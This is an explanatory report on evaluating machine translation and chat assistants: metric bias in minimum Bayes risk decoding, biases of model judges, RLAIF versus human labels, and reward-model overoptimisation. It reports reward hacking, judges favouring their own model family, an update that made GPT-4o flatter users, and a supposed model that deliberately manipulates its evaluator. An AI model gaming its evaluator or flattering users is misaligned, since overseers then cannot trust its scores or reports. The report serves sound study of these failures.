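Take a German sentence that means "The shop opens at nine", and let u be the share of the five words that match in position. Suppose the system generates these candidates:

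| Candidate | Score against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: The shop opens at nine | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B: The store opens at nine | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C: The shop opens at ten | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.7 |

The method picks A, which is correct. C contains a mistake that neither of the others shares, which lowers its average. If B had been "The store opens at ten", A would score 0.6 and 0.8, for an average of 0.7, while C would score 0.8 against both and win. Two of the three candidates would then give the wrong time, and the calculation doesn't use the German sentence. Real systems use COMET or MetricX instead of word matching and may compare more than a hundred candidates, but a translation can still win with a mistake that many candidates share.

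### Why a different metric is a poor check

Developers knew they could not fairly evaluate such a system with the metric that had chosen its translations. Some assumed that using a different metric would solve the problem. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this assumption at Google. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each text in 14 language pairs. They used each of many metrics to select one translation, and scored every selection with all the metrics. For comparison, they used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token, without using a metric.

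Selecting with MetricX cut the average MetricX error from 1.58 to 0.66, as expected. It also raised the XCOMET score from 82.3 to 85.5, although XCOMET was not used in the selection. A developer could easily have read the XCOMET gain as independent confirmation. But chrF, which counts matching runs of characters, fell from 57.2 to 50.3. Translations generally scored higher on metrics similar to the one used to select them.

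Kovacs and colleagues then asked human raters to mark errors in translations of 400 segments in each of six language pairs. Choosing translations with a single trained metric generally did no better than greedy decoding. For Chinese to English, raters found the translations chosen with MetricX significantly worse than the greedy ones, even though they had scored significantly better on XCOMET and other trained metrics.

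In one example, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the Chinese text says that the seller has not sent it yet but can do so in the afternoon. Selecting translations with either MetricX or XCOMET produced a fluent English version in which the seller does not have the item in stock. The MetricX error for this version was 0.26, against 0.66 for the greedy translation, but the human rater gave it a 10-point penalty for accuracy. CometKiwi and COMET22, an older COMET metric, scored it below the greedy translation.

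Because the metrics disagreed, Kovacs and colleagues ranked all 128 candidates by several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. Under this method, a candidate that ranks first on one metric and sixtieth on another loses to one that ranks fifth on both. The best combination mixed trained metrics with overlap metrics such as BLEU. Raters found significantly fewer errors in the translations it selected than in greedy translations, and it was the best method in five of the six language pairs.

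Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from better fluency, and that newer language models are already fluent. If so, selecting with a metric makes newer models' translations less accurate without making them much more fluent. The experiment used one translation model and one rater per translation, so it cannot show how large the effect is in other systems.

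Combining metrics did not keep the WMT25 automatic ranking in line with human judgement. AutoRank combined five scores, and Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward combined BLEU, a trained metric and a judge. Combining metrics helps when they make different mistakes, as Colombo and colleagues' work on the similarity of metrics would suggest, but it cannot provide an independent check on a system already trained on much the same combination.

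### Systems that tuned on metrics and pleased people

The winner of English to Chinese, Algharb, is good evidence on the other side. *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a 14-billion-parameter system from the Chinese company Alibaba that combined training on preferences with minimum Bayes risk decoding. Annotators gave it 88.4, ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT at 88.2 and Gemini at 83.8, although its AutoRank of 4.2 was slightly worse than Gemini's. A system that used metrics to select translations therefore did better with people than would be expected from its automatic score. Algharb also shared first place for English to Ukrainian.

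Direct Quality Optimization, a training method in the WMT25 proceedings, uses a quality-estimation model in place of human preferences, and human raters confirmed that it improved translations. This result is compatible with those of Kovacs and colleagues, because tuning on a metric can both improve a system and inflate its score. Human evaluation is needed to separate the two effects.

### Ranking systems and ranking sentences

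Metrics are better at comparing systems than at choosing among translations of the same passage. Kocmi and colleagues used each metric to sort the competing translations of each paragraph into ten equal bands. For nearly a quarter of the translations, the highest and lowest bands from different metrics were at least six apart. These disagreements matter most in selection and training, which rely on scores for individual translations.

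Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used the WMT25 human ratings to measure how well evaluators make this choice. They used about 200 paragraphs each for English to Chinese and English to Russian, with eight translations per paragraph. None of the evaluators saw a reference. The best of the trained metrics, a version of CometKiwi, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.05 means the metric ordered about 53% of pairs as people did. For Chinese, it picked the best of the eight translations 14% of the time, hardly better than the 12.5% expected by chance.

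Model judges did better when they compared two translations directly. Wu and colleagues had a judge compare every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted the wins. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached a tau of 0.31 for Russian and picked the best translation 36% of the time. The best judge for Chinese reached only 0.23. The human ratings may account for part of the shortfall. When the WMT25 annotators scored the same material, their scores correlated at only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian, so even a perfect evaluator could not have matched them closely.

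### What changed in 2026

For WMT26, the organisers planned to have people evaluate every system, regardless of its automatic scores. This would remove the most serious consequence of AutoRank, which was that poor automatic scores could exclude a system from human evaluation.

The conference also runs a contest for evaluators. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its newest translation models, reproduces some of the contest's 2026 results. The table gives two measures, averaged over eight translation directions. The system measure shows how well an evaluator's comparisons of whole systems match people's. The segment measure shows how well the evaluator's score differences between pairs of translations correlate with people's.

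| Evaluator | Type | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Model judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Model judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Model judge | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET22 | Trained metric | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| XCOMET-XXL | Trained metric | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi22 | Trained metric, no reference | 0.724 | 0.426 |

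Recent model judges scored highest on both measures, without needing a reference. More surprisingly, chrF, which only measures character overlap with a reference, compared systems better than all three trained metrics. This may be because many developers now tune on COMET-type metrics and few tune on chrF, but the table isn't enough to test this. Tencent writes that all the model judges clearly beat the conventional metrics, but in the table the judge based on the older Llama 3.3 model had a lower average than chrF or COMET22.

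Tencent has moved away from trained metrics, which it now says distinguish poorly between strong systems. It built TransRubric, a model judge that checks a translation against a rubric, lists each error with its severity and gives a score from 0 to 100. On the WMT26 data, TransRubric slightly outperformed a plain Gemini 3.6 Flash judge, averaging 0.832 across the two measures against 0.830.

Tencent also compared TransRubric with ten professional annotators on 651 Chinese and English translations. English translation experts created a standard by revising the annotators' own scores, so if anything the comparison favoured the annotators. TransRubric agreed with this standard on 59.9% of pairs. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and seven of the ten scored below TransRubric. Tencent reports that TransRubric is also much more consistent than people, with a typical spread of 3.3 points against 15.6,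 but the first figure compares repeated runs of the same evaluator and the second compares ten different people. A single annotator scoring the same translation ten times might be quite consistent too.

*Hy-MT3* uses TransRubric as its main measure of Tencent's new models, and Tencent also wants an evaluator like this to guide their development. If Tencent tunes models on TransRubric, the evaluator's agreement with annotators on these 651 translations will no longer show how well it judges the tuned models, so people will need to check it again.

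## Chat assistants tuned on preferences written by a model

Tencent trained its translation models partly on scores from a model judge. Developers of chat assistants have also used model judges to produce the preference labels they once bought from people. In 2023, two research groups tested such labels by training one assistant on a model's preferences and another on people's, then asking people which answers they preferred. Their results differed somewhat.

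### How a model judge reaches a verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer can ask a judge for either a comparison or a score. In a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains a question, two answers and an instruction to pick the better one or declare a tie. In single scoring, the prompt contains one answer and a scale. Comparing every pair of systems requires many more judgements as systems are added, since 10 systems make 45 pairs and 100 systems make 4,950. Single scoring requires fewer judgements, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the developer changes the judge.

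Single scores also produce many ties, because models tend to answer in whole numbers. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, found a way round this at Microsoft. Their prompt describes the task and one criterion, such as coherence. The model writes its own list of evaluation steps and then fills in a form with a score from 1 to 5. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so a program can read the probabilities of the five digits and average them:

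score = Σ p(s) · s

Suppose that for one summary the judge gives the digits 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The summary's score is the weighted average of the digits, 3.2. Another summary with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.8, although the most likely digit for both is 3.

These probabilities were not available for GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by running each prompt 20 times and counting the answers. On a standard set of news summaries, G-Eval's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.192 for ROUGE-1 and 0.474 for the best earlier trained metric. Averaging over digits contributed little, since the correlation without it was 0.502.

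A pairwise judge's verdict can depend on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each question and showed them to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. This was a hard test, because the two answers were often nearly equal in quality. Running the same prompt twice will not reveal the problem. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small open models on 100 pairs. Repeating a pair in the same order never changed a verdict, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 of each model's verdicts.

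The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, averaged the judge's probabilities from the two orders. If a judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label for A is 0.55. A reward model can train on that number directly, so an uncertain preference has less influence than a clear one.

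### GPT-4 and the graduate students

Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench is the source of the claim that a strong model judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. It has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions. GPT-4 compared the answers, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes.

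| Answers to the first question | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

In the second row, GPT-4's verdict counts as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. In both rows, GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, but the well-known 85% figure covers only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. Norman and colleagues found that it is also much less impressive after correcting for chance.

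The six models ranged widely in ability, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models being compared were most closely matched, and nearly 100% of the time when they were least closely matched. Preference training normally uses pairs of answers from the same model, which are closely matched, so the 70% figure is a better guide to how accurate a judge's training labels will be.

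Zheng and colleagues also found that a model could gain a lot on MT-Bench without learning much. Training LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations raised its score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. They concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. Some of the gain was probably useful to readers too, since a model without this training often fails to answer the question.

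### Labels guided by written principles

Anthropic had already trained an assistant partly on a model's preferences in 2022, using a method called Constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a model applies them. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes two phases. In the first, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to the principles, and developers train it on the revisions. In the second, it writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI evaluator chooses the one that fits the principles better. These choices train a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning as in InstructGPT. Researchers call this phase reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

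A developer can examine and change a page of principles far more easily than the unwritten standards of a few dozen labellers. But an evaluator that is given a bad principle, or misreads a good one, may repeat the error in every label. The 2025 guide describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias.

Anthropic's experiment could not show whether a model's labels were as good as people's. Lee and colleagues point out that Anthropic trained its reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences and did not compare the two directly.

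The method was well established by 2026. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind preference training, covers AI feedback as one of the field's main branches. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) warns that a judge's biases may spread to new models because judges also label training data. It is less clear how much of the preference data behind commercial assistants comes from models.

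### AlpacaFarm: cheap labels for comparing methods

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built AlpacaFarm so that university researchers could study preference training without paying for human labels. They trained LLaMA 7B on 10,000 example answers, then had it write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled the pairs for about $3,000. The team had selected them from 34 because they agreed with the team on more than 70% of test questions.

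The simulated labellers were 13 combinations of prompts and OpenAI models. Together they agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. They cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, while crowdworkers cost $300. For training, Dubois and colleagues replaced half of the simulated labels with coin tosses, which reversed about a quarter of all the labels. This imitated people's inconsistency and halved the cost to $6.

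They then trained assistants by several methods, once with simulated labels and once with human ones, and compared the assistants' answers with those of text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. Simulated judges evaluated the assistants trained on simulated labels, and people evaluated the rest. The two rankings of methods correlated at 0.98, or 0.94 without the models that other developers had trained. A researcher could therefore find the best training method without hiring people to label or judge answers.

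The win rates themselves were less reliable. The simulated judges preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of text-davinci-003 61.4% of the time, while people preferred them 52.9% of the time.

Good labels for comparing methods also turned out to be bad labels for training an assistant. Dubois and colleagues asked people to judge assistants that they had trained by reinforcement learning on three kinds of preference:

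| Source of the preference labels | Human win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| The 13 simulated labellers, with added noise | 43% |

GPT-4's labels produced just over half the improvement that human labels did. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the five-point gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The noisy labels produced no improvement.

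Dubois and colleagues added noise to their simulated labels to reproduce overoptimisation. It appeared with both the human labels and the noisy simulated labels, but not when a single GPT-4 prompt both labelled the training data and evaluated the results. They attribute its absence to GPT-4's consistency, which makes its preferences easier for a reward model to learn. A developer who relied on that prompt alone would conclude that training could safely continue for much longer than human judgements supported.

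### RLAIF: model labels that matched human ones

Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and model labels more directly. They had PaLM 2 L, a large language model, label pairs of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project and pairs of chatbot replies that Anthropic had collected. People had already labelled the same data. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to tune the smallest version of PaLM 2.

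They then collected about 2,000 test cases, and three people assessed the answers in each. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the raters ranked the answers without ties. The corrected columns give estimated win rates for answers of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Corrected for length | Helpful dialogue | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
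| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Model labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The model's labels worked about as well as the human ones, and Lee and colleagues estimate that they cost less than a tenth as much. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, the model's labels did better. Raters found 88% of replies harmless when the assistant was tuned on the model's labels, compared with 76% for human labels and 64% for the starting model. This doesn't measure how valuable the replies are, since a refusal to answer can be harmless but useless. The 2025 guide to reinforcement learning mentions a later finding that AI feedback made assistants less harmful but sometimes less correct.

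The human-label systems also relied partly on model judgement. Lee and colleagues chose the final version of every tuned system using a model judge and their own reading of a dozen examples.

The choice of raters may partly explain the difference from AlpacaFarm. Dubois and colleagues used the same small group of crowdworkers to label the training data and to judge the results, so an assistant trained on their labels could learn their particular tastes. Lee and colleagues' human labels came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier projects, so the systems trained on them had less of this advantage. The tasks and models also differed, so the two experiments cannot show whether the choice of raters mattered.

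A reward model's agreement with people was a poor guide to its usefulness. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on PaLM's labels 74.2%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. Yet people liked the resulting systems equally. When Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for the labelling model, the prompt that led to the less accurate reward model also led to the better summariser. They concluded that the only real test of a reward model is to tune a system on it and ask people about the results. Cer and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about translation metrics 13 years earlier.

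Even a weak judge's labels could improve a model. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, and when the order of the two summaries was swapped, it chose the same position 56% of the time. Raters preferred a summariser trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. Averaging over both orders probably removed much of the judge's bias and left a weak but useful signal. In another version, the small model replaced the separate reward model and scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, with the scores weighted by their probabilities as in G-Eval. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model as the starting model, and people preferred the tuned assistant 66% of the time.

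### What sways a judge besides quality

A judge's mistakes matter most in training when they consistently favor the same kind of answer, because the model can learn to exploit them. A preference for longer answers was one of the first such biases researchers found. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each list by adding a reworded copy of every item. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

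Newer judges differ in whether they favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from four companies. The Gemini and Llama models favoured longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Style had a much larger effect than length. On a scale where zero means no bias, the effect of style ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of headings and bullet points over plain prose, while the effect of answer order was never above 0.04.

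*Auditing the Judge*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, describes a way to look for judges' biases without starting from a list of known ones. The researchers first examined cases where judges and people disagreed, to find features that might have misled the judges. They then took cases where the two agreed, rewrote an answer to change one feature, and checked whether the judge's verdict changed.

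EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports the average share of verdicts that changed for each of five features:

| Feature | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The subheading of the EconoTimes article gives 28.6% as the mean over all five features, but its text gives that figure for lists alone. The mean over all five is 16%. For GPT-4o, list rewrites reversed 39.4% of verdicts. Some of these reversals may be justified, because rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list can also make it more complete, so a reversal is evidence of bias only if people would have kept their original verdict.

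Changing an answer's length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts, although Soumik found the same model almost neutral about length. Both results could be right, because a judge that sometimes favours the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one can change its verdict often without preferring either on average.

Judges may also favour text from their own family of models. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score summaries by professional writers and by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores even when people preferred the human ones, but people's preferences were very inconsistent, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 was wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percentage points higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 did the same by 25 points, but they had too little data to conclude that the models were biased. *Accounting for Bias Enables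 Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reanalysed GPT-4's MT-Bench verdicts with a statistical model and estimated that GPT-4 favoured both longer answers and models from its own family.

Family bias is especially problematic when the same judge is used to train and evaluate an assistant, much as similar metrics were used to train and rank Tencent's translation system. Liu and colleagues warned that language models could reinforce their own habits in this way.

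### Correcting for length

Developers can deal with order bias by asking twice, but an answer has only one length. They can instead estimate how much length affects the verdicts and subtract that effect. Lee and colleagues did this for their human ratings with a regression of roughly this form:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid( a + b · (length of A / length of B − 1) )

The program fits a and b to the verdicts, then sets the two lengths equal, which leaves only a. In the summary experiment, the model-label system's summaries averaged 164 characters and the starting model's 132, a ratio of 1.24. With a = 0.36 and b = 2.2, the formula gives a win rate of 71% at that ratio and 59% at equal length, which matches the table. More than half of the apparent lead over 50% was therefore associated with length.

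The best-known use of this idea is length-controlled AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval grew out of AlpacaFarm and ranks assistants by how often a model judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed competitor. Its early rankings strongly favoured longer answers. Dubois and colleagues report that ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons with no length limit, while their best assistant won 44%. When they asked ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters, people slightly preferred their assistant. The length-controlled version, which followed in 2024, fits a regression to the judge's verdicts and predicts what each assistant's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the competitor's.

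This makes it harder to rank higher by padding answers, but an assistant can still gain from headings, lists or a professional tone. The correction also can't distinguish padding from useful detail. All five of Soumik's judges usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, as readers would. If better assistants write longer answers because they include more of what the user needs, controlling for length will remove some of their real advantage. The correction applies only to the ranking, so an assistant trained on a judge's uncorrected labels can still become long-winded.

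The Microsoft and Yonsei team extended the regression approach to the other features they had found. According to EconoTimes, it corrected about 31.8% of the preference shifts caused by bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) instead has the judge criticise its own verdict for a particular bias and then decide again, so a developer has to know which bias to name. Soumik's best combination of corrections raised the agreement of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 7.5 points, to 71%, the highest of any judge and method he tested.

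*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends giving each criterion to a separate evaluator, so that polished writing does not raise the accuracy score. Google also recommends running at least two different models and checking them against human experts with a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

### People have some of the same biases

A defender of model judges can reply that people like long answers and lists too. Dubois and colleagues found that their crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and their simulated labellers 64%. When only one answer contained a list, people chose it 69% of the time and the simulated labellers 63%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and model judges. If the aim is to predict which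 answer people will choose, favouring lists as people do makes a judge more accurate, and correcting the bias could reduce its agreement with them.

This is a good reason to trust judges to predict preferences, but a weaker reason to trust them to identify valuable text. Judges and people can also have similar preferences on average but disagree about particular answers. The simulated labellers liked long answers about as often as people did, but matched the human majority only 65% of the time. The Microsoft and Yonsei team collected 1,830 cases in which people and judges clearly disagreed.

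The other reply is that the worst results come from old judges. Newer ones do make some of these mistakes less often. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that the more accurate ones were generally less sensitive to order, although MiniMax-M2.7, a recent model, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. The best judge reached a kappa of 0.620 on one of the paper's datasets, compared with 0.562 for people, so Zheng and colleagues' claim held up after a correction for chance, at least on that dataset.

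Family bias has not improved in the same way. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models favoured their own output no less, and sometimes more. A developer can avoid some of this bias by choosing a judge from another company.

Human raters are less likely to catch biases they share with the model judge. Lee and colleagues' raters preferred the tuned summaries 71% of the time, and only correcting for length showed how much smaller the improvement might be. A developer who trains on a judge's labels therefore needs people to compare answers of similar length and format, or to test whether the answers helped them.

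## A reward model pushed too far

Stiennon and colleagues' summariser and Dubois and colleagues' chat assistant both showed overoptimisation. Finding exactly when the text starts to get worse is expensive, because each stage of tuning needs its own human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI avoided that cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

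Researchers have treated overoptimisation as a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart's work on monetary policy.

### A large model in place of people

The large model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then tuned a text-writing model against each small reward model and scored the results with both that reward model and the gold model.

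A small reward model learns about the gold scores only from these comparisons, just as an ordinary reward model learns people's preferences only from their labels. But the gold model takes little compute to run and always gives the same text the same score. Gao and colleagues could therefore measure the gold score at every stage of tuning and detect small changes that disagreements between human labellers would have hidden.

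One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a 12-million-parameter reward model picked from n candidates.

| n | Highest-scoring answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole for exploring rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
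| 30,000 | A pothole that lets in water and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small model scored the right answer highest among 10 candidates, but among 100 it scored a tornado highest. Results on single questions are erratic, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The last row also shows a weakness of the method, because the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which a person would not do.

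The experiment therefore measures how far a small reward model departs from the large gold model, which has faults of its own. Both started from GPT-3 models, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. Human labellers are also less consistent than the gold model, and they sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out this last problem, which matters for cases such as the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

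### How the gold score rises and falls

To describe how hard they had tuned a model, Gao and colleagues measured how far it had moved from the starting model. Their measure, the KL divergence, is the average of the logarithm in InstructGPT's drift penalty, taken over the tuned model's own answers. For best-of-n, it follows directly from the number of candidates:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.8 for 16 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues then took d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

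best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The gain is the rise in the average gold score since the start of tuning, in standard deviations. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A larger a makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger b makes it peak sooner and lower.

Take best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.1. The gain is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. By d = 8 it has fallen back to 1.6, and at d = 10 it is zero, so the text is no better than it was before tuning. In general, the peak lies at d = a/2b and has a height of a²/4b. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the height, which is a slip.)

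Best-of-n would need about 200 billion candidates to reach d = 5, so a developer using it with this reward model would never see the decline. With b = 0.25, the peak would be only 1.0 and would come at d = 2, which takes about 150 candidates and is easy to reach.

The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly after its peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36 and does not return to zero until d = 7.4. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

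Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data they used to choose it.

Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so the same d does not mean the same amount of tuning in both methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

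### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models allowed more tuning before the decline. For reinforcement learning, the constant a stayed nearly the same at every size, while b fell steadily as the reward model grew. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with size, so a developer could estimate the peak for a large reward model from experiments with small ones.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Training a reward model on the same 2,000 comparisons four times only lowered its loss from 0.686 to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

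Gao and colleagues tuned models of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size mattered less than they had expected. The larger model gained less from tuning because it wrote better answers to begin with, but the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from their untuned versions.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain grows with the number of comparisons, M. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and chose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log M. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 40%. A formula using log M without the square root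 fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or to its square root fitted much worse.

Their theory also implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons when tuning. Stopping short of that gives up some improvement, and going further risks overoptimisation. No people rated the answers in this study either.

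### Lucky errors and unfamiliar text

A reward model can agree well with people on ordinary text and still fail in tuning for two separate reasons.

One explanation for the decline is that choosing the highest score also selects for answers the evaluator has overrated. Suppose the quality of a system's answers varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator adds a random error of the same size. The best score among 100 answers will average about 3.5 points above the mean, of which half is quality and half is error. Among 10,000 answers, the best score averages about 5.4, of which 2.7 is quality. The score overstates the improvement by a growing amount, but the answers keep getting better. Gao and colleagues prove that normally distributed errors of this kind can never make the gold score fall, so they cannot explain the decline on their own.

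The other reason is that tuning produces text unlike anything in the evaluator's training data. Suppose an evaluator has seen only answers of up to 200 words, and within that range each extra 100 words made an answer one point better. It learns to add one point per 100 words, makes no random errors, and scores perfectly on a test set of similar answers. But readers stop benefiting at 300 words and take off a point for every further 100. If tuning lengthens the answers to 600 words, the evaluator will give them 6 points and readers will give them 0, which is less than they gave the shorter answers.

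More labels on ordinary answers would reduce the random errors in the first example but would not help with the second, where the evaluator needs labels on long answers. Gao and colleagues think random error mainly lowers a, while unfamiliar text mainly produces the b term and therefore the decline. They had seen the length problem in other experiments with InstructGPT, where tuned models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

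They also described a third possibility, in which a model deliberately manipulates its evaluator. They did not think their models could do this, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

### What the remedies achieve

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the drift penalty from InstructGPT's training worked only by ending training sooner. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the small reward model's score was higher with it, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. They caution that other training settings might give a different result.

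If the penalty only stops tuning early, a developer could instead save every version of the model and choose the best one afterwards. The developer would have to ask people to compare versions at intervals, because a real project has no gold model to show where the peak was, and the reward model's score keeps rising past it.

Fresh human labels should help more, since they cover the kind of text that the tuned model now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of dividing the tuning into k rounds and training a new reward model before each one. For reinforcement learning, the extra gain would be

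b · d · log k

In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to 3.24. This figure is calculated, not measured, and assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances covered in each round add up. The calculation must fail at some point, since otherwise endless rounds would bring endless improvement.

A cheaper option is to train an ensemble of several reward models and use their average or lowest score, so that an answer has to do well with all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. One, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), is subtitled "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles help when the reward models make different errors, much as mixing unlike metrics helped Kovacs and colleagues choose better translations.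 They don't help if every model learned the same preference for long answers from the same labels.

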